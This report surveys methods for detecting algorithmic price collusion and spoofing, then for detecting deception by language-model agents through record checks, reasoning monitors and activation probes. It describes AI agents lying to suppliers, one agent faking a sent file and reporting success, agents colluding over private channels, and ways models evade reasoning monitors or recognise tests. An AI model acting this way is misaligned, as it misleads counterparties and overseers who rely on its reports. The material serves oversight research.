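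The descriptions would work only if the model believed them. Asking about this during a negotiation could make the model suspicious, so the experimenter could instead show the transcript to a separate copy afterwards. The experimenter would ask the copy whether the supplier seemed real and whether anyone seemed to be assessing the emails. The copy's answers might differ from what the first model assumed, but the experimenter could use them to find descriptions that were obviously unconvincing.

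The last step would be to run the same model, with the same instructions, in a real business that buys from real wholesalers. Without the model's knowledge, a person would check each email before it was sent, recording and correcting any invented quote so that no supplier was misled. If the model tried to lie about as often as it had to simulated suppliers described as real, researchers could use the cheaper simulations to estimate how it would behave in similar businesses. If the rates differed, the descriptions had failed to reproduce something about the real business that affected the model's behaviour.

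## Detecting collusion and manipulation from market behaviour

A researcher can rerun a simulated market as often as necessary, but a competition authority usually sees only the prices that firms charged. If it also has a seller's internal records, it can estimate whether the seller was passing up profit. It needs something close to a working copy of the market to find out how a rival would have responded to a price cut that never happened.

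### Screening prices and margins

A screen is an inexpensive statistical search for markets that deserve a closer look. In *Detecting Cartels*, Harrington (2004) separates screening from verification, which must rule out competitive explanations, and from prosecution, where US courts also expect some evidence of coordination. In *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, Harrington and Imhof describe how a screen justified a surprise inspection in the case of South Africa's cement cartel. The inspection led members to apply for leniency and ended in convictions.

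Harrington advises against treating high margins as a sign of collusion. Firms can also earn them because they hold patents, their products differ greatly or customers find it hard to compare prices, and he suspects that all of these are much more common than cartels. A sudden rise in margins is more suspicious, since any change in costs or demand large enough to explain it should be easy to find.

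Unusually steady prices are another warning sign, because cartel members have to coordinate each price change, whereas a competing firm changes its price whenever doing so is profitable. In the frozen perch cartel that Harrington and Imhof describe, the average price fell from 3.54 to 2.97 after the cartel ended, and the standard deviation rose from 2.2% to 9.5% of the average price. Cost variation also rose, but proportionally much less, from 15.8% to 22.1%.

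A third kind of screen looks for abrupt changes. In 123 of 139 Japanese auctions for road-paving contracts, the winning bid was between 91% and 95% of the maximum allowed. In the other 16, it was exactly the minimum allowed. Harrington and Imhof attribute the gap to a cartel that occasionally broke down or had to fight off outsiders.

Pricing software can produce these patterns without a cartel. A program that ignores changes in cost will keep its price steady, and a firm that installs new software may change its pricing abruptly. A study of German petrol stations used such breaks to identify which stations had adopted software. In the Kyle market, traders who had wrongly given up on large orders earned more than competing traders would, although nobody was punishing deviations. A screen based on profits would flag both these traders and an enforced cartel.

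Screens can also miss learned collusion. Prices cycled in about a third of Calvano and colleagues' sessions, so a screen for steady prices might miss collusion in those markets. Harrington and Imhof describe machine-learning classifiers trained on Swiss construction cartels, but a classifier trained on bid-rigging by people may not detect collusion between two Q-learners.

### Why most alarms can be false

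Even an accurate screen can be wrong about most of the markets it flags. Suppose that 5% of markets are collusive, and that a screen flags 90% of the collusive markets and 10% of the competitive ones. Out of 1,000 markets, it flags 45 of the 50 collusive ones and 95 of the 950 competitive ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged markets, or 32%, are collusive. If 1% of markets were collusive, only 8% of the flagged markets would be collusive.

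Harrington makes the same point about screening for conditions that favour collusion, such as few firms and similar products. He thinks most markets that seem ideal for collusion have no cartel, because cartels are rare in most economies.

*The value of screening tools in cartel cases* (Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues, 2023) shows that using several screens together can reduce false alarms. In the example above, requiring markets to also fail a second screen with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the share of flagged markets that are collusive to 81%, but would miss 19% of cartels instead of 10%. But errors are often related. Software that holds its price fixed would fail both a test for steady prices and a test for whether prices follow costs. If the second screen repeated 60% of the first one's false alarms, the share would rise only to 42%.

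Firms may also change their behaviour once they know about a screen. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) provide evidence that cartels adapt to oversight. They recommend "safe tests", which neither hurt competitive industries nor create new ways to collude. In some settings, such tests can make collusion impossible to sustain.

### Estimating regret from a seller's records

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing each seller separately. They consider a seller non-collusive if its prices are close to the most profitable response to the market it faces, and they measure how far it falls short as regret. Let c be the seller's unit cost and x(p) the quantity it would have sold in a given period at price p, with its rivals' prices unchanged. Its profit at that price is u(p) = (p − c) · x(p), and:

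regret = largest average of [u(σ(p)) − u(p)] over all replacement rules σ

A replacement rule σ replaces each price a seller charged with another, such as every 1.78 with 1.62. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, two firms that both charge 1.78 earn about 0.32 each per period. Either could have earned about 0.35 by charging 1.62, so each has a regret of about 0.03. Two firms at the Nash price have no regret.

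A simpler measure would compare the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned, but Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass it. In their example, the seller can tell which buyers place a low value on both firms' products. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price as its rival. No single price would have earned more, because a single price cannot suit both groups. But the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, which the replacement rule detects.

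The auditor cannot see what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. Hartline and colleagues therefore require the seller to choose its price at random from a list each period, usually favouring one price but giving every other price some chance. The seller records these probabilities, the price drawn and the quantity sold. To estimate sales at a given price, the auditor takes each period in which the seller charged that price and divides the quantity sold by the probability of drawing it. The auditor counts every other period as zero, then averages over all periods.

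For example, suppose a seller charges 1.62 with a probability of 5% and sells to 57% of customers when it does. It will charge that price in about 50 of 1,000 periods. Each of those periods counts 20 times, so the estimate is 50 × 20 × 0.57 / 1,000, or 0.57, which matches the true share. The auditor can then calculate what the seller would have earned by charging 1.62 more often.

The auditor may not know the seller's cost either. Hartline and colleagues assume only that it lies within some range and use the value in that range that gives the seller the lowest regret. A seller charging high prices can therefore appear to have little regret. Under Calvano and colleagues' demand formula, a price of 1.78 is the most profitable response to a rival's price of 1.78 if the unit cost is about 1.35. The true cost is 1, but an auditor who considered any cost up to 1.40 plausible would find almost no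 regret.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) tested the audit on Q-learners that had settled on high prices. The audit detected their regret when the assumed cost range was narrow, but they could pass when the range extended far beyond their true cost. The paper also makes the audit less demanding for sellers that never charge certain prices, such as a shop that uses 2.99 but not 3.00. For those prices, the auditor assumes the worst outcome for the seller that the data allow.

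Passing the audit is evidence that the seller's prices were close to the most profitable response for some plausible cost, given what its prices reveal about its information. It does not show that the seller has that cost or that its algorithm would behave the same way against another rival. Failing does not prove collusion, because a Q-learner that never discovered the benefit of undercutting has the same regret as one that keeps prices high because undercutting would be punished. Hartline and colleagues accept this, arguing that it is reasonable to require sellers to use low-regret algorithms because they already exist. A regulator who adopted this rule would not have to decide whether high prices came from threats or from mistakes.

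The amount of data the test requires is a serious obstacle. Suppose a seller chooses among ten prices between 0 and 1, always giving each at least a 1% chance and one of them exactly 1%. With a target regret of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the test's margin of error is so wide that even a perfectly competitive seller could not pass before about 1.7 billion periods, or 54 years at one price per second. The margin is designed for the worst case, and Hartline and colleagues list tests that need less data as future work.

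Regret can also measure how much a group of agents harms a shared task. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study teams of language models that are supposed to cooperate on jobs such as transferring hospital patients. They define regret as the difference between the team's best possible score and its score when some members pursue their own aims. The best score may be unknown in practice, so they suggest using the same team's score without collusion as the benchmark, which also avoids mistaking poor coordination for collusion.

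Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in each team a private channel and compared what the agents wrote with what they did. Across nineteen models, both showed signs of collusion, even when nobody had asked for it. But agents also often planned to collude and then chose actions that were not collusive. These results show why a market auditor should not treat incriminating messages as proof of harmful action, or their absence as proof of innocence, although the study itself had no firms competing for customers.

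### Forcing a deviation in a copied market

Tran and Yu designed a four-part audit to test directly whether a rival would punish a price cut, which neither prices nor regret shows.

The first part is a paired test in which Tran and Yu copy a running market, including each agent's history, notes and future random draws. They force one agent to deviate in the copy and let both versions continue. Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and one is forced to cut its price to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival matches the cut, the rival's price in the next period will be 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original. Dividing that difference of 0.18 by the forced cut of 0.18 gives a response of 1. A firm interested only in its current profit would have a response of about 0.4, lowering its price by about 0.07.

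Sharing the random draws matters because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Between separate runs, this variation could easily hide the difference between a cut of 0.07 and one of 0.18. With shared draws, the two versions should stay identical until the forced cut changes what the agents see. When Tran and Yu copied markets without forcing a deviation, models on their own servers gave the same answer in 94–98% of cases. Models accessed through OpenAI's service did so in only 23–45% of cases, which makes the results for those models noisier but does not bias them.

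To see whether the deviation was profitable, Tran and Yu compare the deviating firm's profit in the two versions over the period of the cut and the next four to eight periods. In their trading tests, Koulouris and Campajola also check whether the rival's change in behaviour is large enough to account for the deviating agent's loss. Without this check, an auditor might blame the rival for a loss that the deviating agent caused by its own later trades.

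The second part uses placebos, which are agents with no reason or no opportunity to collude, such as a trader alone in the market or a model told that only the current period matters. One placebo prevented a false positive. Qwen3-32B responded to a price cut more strongly than current profit would justify, which looked like punishment, but the version with no reason to care about the future responded the same way. Another placebo casts doubt on evidence from ordinary price data. Fish and colleagues found that prompted models charged more after a rival's high price, and Tran and Yu reproduced this pattern with a version of gpt-oss-20b that considered only current profit.

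In the third part, the auditor changes the scale, such as the currency unit or the size of the noise traders' orders, to expose fixed habits. One example is the habit that a language model learned in the Kyle market, of ordering one unit for every unit by which the asset's value exceeds its average. For two such traders, Tran and Yu's index, which is 0 at the Nash level and 1 at the cartel level, is:

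collusion index = 4 · (1 − √2/s)

Here s is the size of the noise traders' orders relative to those in the standard market. The index is about −1.66 when s is 1 and 1.17 when s is 2, although the traders follow the same rule in both markets. Passing this test does not show that an agent is behaving strategically.

The last part checks that the audit can detect punishment by agents known to punish. The audit detected it in Q-learners in the pricing game and in Qwen3-8B pricing agents that Tran and Yu had instructed to respond to a price cut by charging the Nash price for a period. The Qwen3-8B agents lowered their price by 1.72 for each unit of the forced cut.

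The audit did not detect a significant response from one group of traders that Tran and Yu had told to punish. These traders saw only the total of all orders, including the random ones. Random orders probably kept setting off their punishment, so a real deviation made little difference. Tran and Yu label the result "false alarms"; if so, the traders raised them, not the audit. The case also shows that an instruction to punish may not produce punishment that the audit can measure.

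The audit forces deviations of only one period, so it could miss an agent that punishes only persistent cheating. Its most important limitation is that the auditor must copy the market and every agent in it. A regulator cannot copy a city's petrol stations, their customers and the software of several competing vendors. Tran and Yu suggest rebuilding the market in a sandbox or comparing deviations across similar real markets. The first option requires the firms to hand over their software, and its results depend on how realistic the sandbox is. The second would not have the shared random draws, so the auditor would need many more price cuts for the same precision.

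### Looking for spoofing in order records

An exchange has better data for detecting spoofing than a competition authority has for detecting collusion. It records when each order arrives, changes, trades or disappears, and which member sent it, so investigators can search for the spoofing sequence itself.

Cancellations alone are weak evidence of manipulation, because fast traders routinely cancel most of their orders as prices change. Their timing is more informative. Suppose a trader cancels its large buy offers within a second 90% of the time when it has just sold, but only 10% of the time when its sell order is still waiting. This suggests the buy offers were there to help it sell. An honest dealer that has just sold usually wants to buy the asset back, so it has a reason to keep its buy offer or replace it with a better one.

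Investigators still need to rule out innocent explanations for the pattern. The sale may have coincided with news that made the trader withdraw all its offers, or the trader may have wanted to either buy or sell, but not both. Investigators can compare the trader's behaviour with that of others at the same moments and check whether the pattern recurs over many days. They also need to link accounts across exchanges, since a trader may place the misleading order in one market and profit in another.

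Byrd's neural network automated part of this work, but a high score meant only that a trader resembled his hand-written spoofer. Real surveillance systems have a similar weakness if they are trained only on past cases, and manipulators can adapt to any detector they know about. When spoofing is rare, most alerts can also be false even if the detector is fairly accurate. If one trader in 1,000 is spoofing, and a system detects 90% of spoofers but wrongly flags 1% of other traders, only about 8% of the traders it flags will be spoofers.

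### Agreement, intent and learned behaviour

According to an OECD paper on cartels, economists see collusion when firms share beliefs about strategies that keep prices above the competitive level, while courts look for the actions firms took to establish those beliefs. In the United States, they usually look for evidence of an agreement. In 1993, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement, as "not in itself unlawful". Hartline, Long and Zhang explain that courts can infer an agreement from parallel prices only if additional evidence tends to rule out independent decisions.

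If two Q-learners never communicate, a court has little evidence that they agreed to collude. Even if a forced deviation showed that each punishes the other, this would only establish their strategy, not an agreement. The emails in which language models fixed prices in Andon Labs' simulations would be better evidence, but a court would still have to decide whether a firm had agreed to something that its software wrote without its knowledge.

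Antitrust law requires an agreement partly because courts have no practical alternative. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors would react. Pricing software makes such an order more practical. A regret audit in effect requires an algorithm to respond to its rivals' current prices and ignore how they may react later. Regulators could also inspect source code or test algorithms on simulated inputs. However, it is hard to predict a neural network's behaviour from its code, and an algorithm that behaves well in a test may collude in situations the test did not cover.

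Recent legislation deals mainly with shared software. California's Assembly Bill 325, passed in October 2025 and effective January 2026, amended the state's main antitrust law to cover any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The amendment prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes claims under the antitrust law easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Two firms that separately train their own Q-learners do not seem to share an algorithm in this sense. It is less clear whether two shops that give the same language model similar instructions do.

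New York's law, also enacted in October 2025 and effective that December, is narrower. It prohibits residential landlords from setting rents with software that collects data from several landlords and recommends prices or other terms to them. RealPage, which makes the best-known software of this kind, challenged the law in federal court in November 2025. A separate New York law requires many sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, but it does not address coordination between sellers.

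The European Union relies on its general competition rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm cannot escape responsibility by blaming its pricing algorithm. But EU law allows firms to adapt independently to their competitors' behaviour, and separately trained agents that only observe each other's prices may be doing just that.

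Since 2010, the US Commodity Exchange Act has defined spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". When a person designs the strategy, investigators can look for evidence of intent in instructions and messages. At the 2015 trial of Michael Coscia, the first trader criminally convicted of spoofing in the US, the programmer of his software testified about what Coscia had asked for. Nobody instructed Byrd's Q-learner to spoof, and its table of estimated values does not show whether it meant to cancel an order when placing it. A prosecutor might have a stronger case against a firm that kept running such an agent after an exchange had warned it about the pattern.

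The EU's Market Abuse Regulation fits learned spoofing better, because its definition of manipulation includes orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. An investigator would not have to show what the algorithm intended, but would still have to distinguish a misleading order from a genuine one that the trader cancelled for good reason.

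## Detecting deception from a model's reasoning and internal activity

A Q-learner chooses its actions from a table of estimated profits, which contains no statements for an investigator to check. With an agent built on a language model, investigators can examine the reasoning it writes before it acts, the notes it keeps for later, the messages it sends, and its activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each word). Researchers have used all of these to work out whether an agent misled someone deliberately.

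### Checking statements against records

The simplest method compares an agent's statements with its context, the text available to it at that moment. Andon Labs uses this method to tell whether an agent lied to a supplier or made an error, unless the agent's reasoning already shows that it made up a figure.

Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 for soft drinks whether it could match a price of $2.45. Two steps later, Grok told another supplier that the first wholesaler charged $2.45. Andon Labs count this as a lie. If the wholesaler had quoted $2.55 months earlier and the message had dropped out of Grok's context, the same claim would have counted as an error, unless Grok's reasoning showed that it had invented the price.

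The rule does not quite prove that a model knew the truth. Grok's messages also included $2.45 as the price it had asked for, and a careless model could confuse a requested price with the real one. To check for this, an experimenter could copy the agent just before it writes the email and ask the copy what the wholesaler charges. If the copy answered $2.55, confusion would be an unlikely explanation.

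In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied a similar check to everyday tasks such as returning purchases, sorting email and splitting bills. They put nine models under pressure in 477 variants of these tasks, for example by making a tool fail or threatening the agent's future use. A judge model then compared each agent's report with a log of what the agent had seen and done. The log was in time order, so a result counted as known only from the turn after it appeared. The judge looked for false claims, omissions and evasive wording, but did not penalise an agent that admitted it had failed.

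In one task, an agent had to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem, while another created a text file with the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the label. The second agent received a higher task-completion score, so a developer who used that score as a reward would have reinforced the false report.

The result also depends on whose beliefs the researchers check. Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive reports among the runs the judge could decide, but Andon Labs found that it lied to suppliers. *AgentDecept* counts only statements that mislead the user, so it excludes lies to suppliers. A shop owner could therefore receive accurate reports from an agent that deceives the people it trades with.

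### Monitors that read written reasoning

Checking against records only works for statements that can be true or false. A firm that charges 1.80 has made no such statement, so we cannot tell from records whether it is colluding. But many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a second model can read it for signs of a plan.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, examined how far such reasoning can be trusted in the pricing game that Fish and colleagues used. Nine models set prices for 300 rounds in two-firm markets, and eight of them also played in three-firm markets. For each model in the two-firm market, Lee and Park compared the influences it described, such as a rival's price affecting its own, with the influences they detected statistically in the prices, sales and profits. They called the reasoning faithful when the two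 matched.

Faithfulness was a poor guide to collusion. Across the nine models, it had no clear relationship to the profit index. With two firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a profit index of 0.98 and one of the lowest faithfulness scores, 0.68 out of 1. A regulator that investigated only models with unfaithful reasoning would have missed GPT-5, which had the highest faithfulness score, 0.94, but still had a profit index of 0.56.

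The paper's subtitle goes further and claims that monitoring the chain of thought "cannot detect collusion". The main experiments do not test this, because they measure faithfulness and do not include a monitor that tries to flag collusion. Lee and Park themselves write that a regulator could recognise coordination by the Claude models from their reasoning alone, since these models stated cooperative intentions and priced accordingly. Sonnet's low score may also simply reflect prices that hardly moved, which would have given a statistical test little chance of detecting what influenced them.

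A model can earn more than the Nash profit without stating any intention to cooperate. The open models in the study never used cooperative language. Most earned less than the Nash profit, but Mistral 7B earned slightly more (an index of 0.18 with two firms and 0.10 with three). A monitor searching for cooperative language would not have flagged Mistral 7B, although profits this close to the Nash level may come from a pricing habit rather than coordination.

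A monitor can also mistake talk of collusion for actual collusion. Tran and Yu found that GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Open models also wrote about them, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated when a rival cut its price. When they let traders based on Qwen3-8B send one message per period, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no trader responded when another deviated. A monitor that treated such proposals as evidence of a cartel would have raised false alarms in most periods.

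How often a model writes about retaliation may still be informative, since the one model that retaliated also wrote about it most. Fish and colleagues also showed that replacing a model's written reasoning can change the prices it sets. Written reasoning therefore gives an investigator good reason to run a forced-deviation test, but it cannot replace the test.

### Shorter reasoning and evaluation awareness

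Monitors may also have less reasoning to read in future. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's does. OpenAI tested monitors that saw only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or both. The reasoning-only monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra writes less reasoning and sometimes almost none. The actions-only monitor did better on Astra, in one test because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done.

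Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI gave the models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, GPT-5.5 followed them in only 1.7% of cases of moderate length, while Sol managed 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model with this ability could keep a simple plan out of its reasoning. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning that it needs for a task inside unrelated text. When instructed to commit sabotage without being noticed, Astra almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions.

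These tests did not involve markets, where losing written reasoning could matter more. OpenAI notes that very destructive actions are usually incriminating in themselves, while subtle misconduct can look like an honest mistake. A high price is one of the subtle cases. Losing written reasoning would have less effect on checks against records. Without it, Andon Labs could still catch a model that contradicted a price in its context, but once the true price was no longer in the context, they could not tell whether the model had invented a price or misremembered it.

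Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, also limits every kind of monitoring. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding work, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it observed were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

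In the coding simulation, however, awareness of being tested did not seem to explain Astra's better behaviour. Astra received 53% fewer serious misconduct flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded cases in which either model had mentioned being tested. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Astra mentioned tests more often even though it generally writes less, so its awareness may have increased by more than its mentions did.

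### How a linear probe works

A probe does not depend on what the model chooses to write. As a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers record a model's activations during honest and deceptive responses, then use logistic regression to choose the weights that best separate the two groups. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of zero. A response with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would have a total of 2.5 and a score of 0.92, while one with activations of 0.2 and 1.4 would have a total of −1 and a score of 0.27. A probe that flagged everything above 0.9 would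 flag only the first response.

Lowering a probe's threshold catches more lies but causes more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones.

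In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tried probes on the insider-trading experiment, in which a model hides an illegal trade from its manager. They trained one probe on factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and another on short role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie. They then tested both on trading reports in which Llama-3.3-70B had lied without being told to.

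*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, of the methods it tested, logistic regression was best at telling deceptive responses from text unrelated to deception. This is a lenient comparison, because a report about an illegal trade differs from ordinary text in subject as well as honesty. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also compared deceptive with honest responses, which is closer to what a trading firm would need.

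### Probes in new settings

Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) retested eight earlier probes, including several by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They asked models factual questions, either normally or after telling them to play a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. The probe trained on honesty instructions had an AUROC of 0.86 when true answers followed a normal prompt and false answers followed the character prompt. Its AUROC fell to 0.44 when both followed the character prompt, so the probe had apparently been relying on the prompt. The role-play probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.94 to 0.82.

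In another test, the model was told to answer a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in a different type of bracket and an incorrect one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, some below 0.1, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect disobedience instead of falsehood. The exception failed badly on other tests. A business agent told to do whatever it takes to raise its bank balance may be following instructions when it lies to a supplier, so a probe with this flaw could rate the lie as honest.

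Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included examples in which the obedient answer was false. It had an AUROC of 0.98 in the character test. It also scored perfectly in the bracket test, although they had designed its training data to remove that weakness. Other weaknesses probably remain, since one older probe passed all the tests of this kind on a different model but scored only 0.17 in the character test.

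Probes may also detect lies a model was instructed to tell more easily than lies it tells of its own accord. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an overall score of 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter model. The detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed lies, but only 0.53 and 0.72 on spontaneous ones, depending on how it was trained. Nobody had told the models in Andon Labs' simulations to lie, so the supplier quotes they invented count as spontaneous lies.

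Probes also detect some types of lie better than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked on the others but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Most of the deception Andon Labs saw from agents running real vending machines resembled these lies.

More varied training data can fix some of these problems. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on clean tests became unreliable when the writing style changed. Probes trained on several styles reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on styles not used in training.

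RL can also make a probe less reliable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes evidence that, after RL on tasks with checkable answers, probes from the same domain still work but deception probes from other domains get worse. A firm that trained an agent on profit would therefore need to retest its probe afterwards. Using the probe's score as part of the reward would also be risky, as Byrd's penalty for spoofing was, because models rewarded for evading a monitor can learn to do so.

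### Larger probes and more varied lies

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to overcome these failures with more data and more complex probes. Their dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and their largest probe combines activations from many words and several layers. They trained it to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false, to avoid having to define an intention to deceive. In most of the data, the text shows what the model should have known, as in Andon Labs' rule.

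The probes were tested on coding agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their normal work. After each action, the test inserted a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, then compared the probe's scores for "yes" and "no". In one set of tasks, the probe's AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference is small, but a probe takes far less compute to run.

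Another experiment shows that activations can reveal lies that the text does not. Two versions of a model both denied having a certain hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth. With the reasoning removed, nobody could have told from the text which one was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies while wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials. As with screens for cartels, most of the denials it flagged could still be honest if lies were rare, so a person would have to check them.

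Both results come from models that researchers had given something to hide. Such probes would detect an invented price only if a spontaneous lie during a negotiation produces similar activations.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | What it detects | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking records | Messages and a full log of what the agent saw | False claims and omissions about recorded facts | Can mistake confusion for lying; cannot assess a price |
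| Reading the reasoning | The model's original reasoning | Plans that the model writes down | Misses unwritten plans and flags plans the model never carries out |
| Linear probe | Activations and labelled examples | Responses that resemble the lies in its training data | Can track obedience or style instead; often weak on spontaneous lies |
| Larger probe with varied training | Activations and much more labelled data | Statements that the model probably believes are false | Not designed to detect statements that are true but misleading |

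Outside researchers often lack the access these methods need. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents' transcripts through a separate open model and trained probes on that model's activations. Such a probe may detect signs of deception in the text, but it cannot reveal information the original agent had but left out.

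### Testing a probe on supplier quotes

Records from a simulated business could provide labels for a more relevant test. An experimenter could have an open model run the business, then use Andon Labs' rule to sort the prices it quotes to suppliers into true and false. Both groups would come from the same kind of negotiation under the same instructions, so a probe could not separate them by subject or by whether the model was obeying instructions. The experimenter would train the probe on other material and set its threshold before looking at the quoted prices.

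The test would need many honest quotes as well as lies. To establish with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of honest quotes trigger an alarm, the experimenter would have to run the probe on about 300 of them without a single alarm. The experimenter could then train the model on profit and repeat the test with the same probe. If the probe now missed more lies, a new probe trained on the updated model's activations would show whether the signal had disappeared or only changed form.
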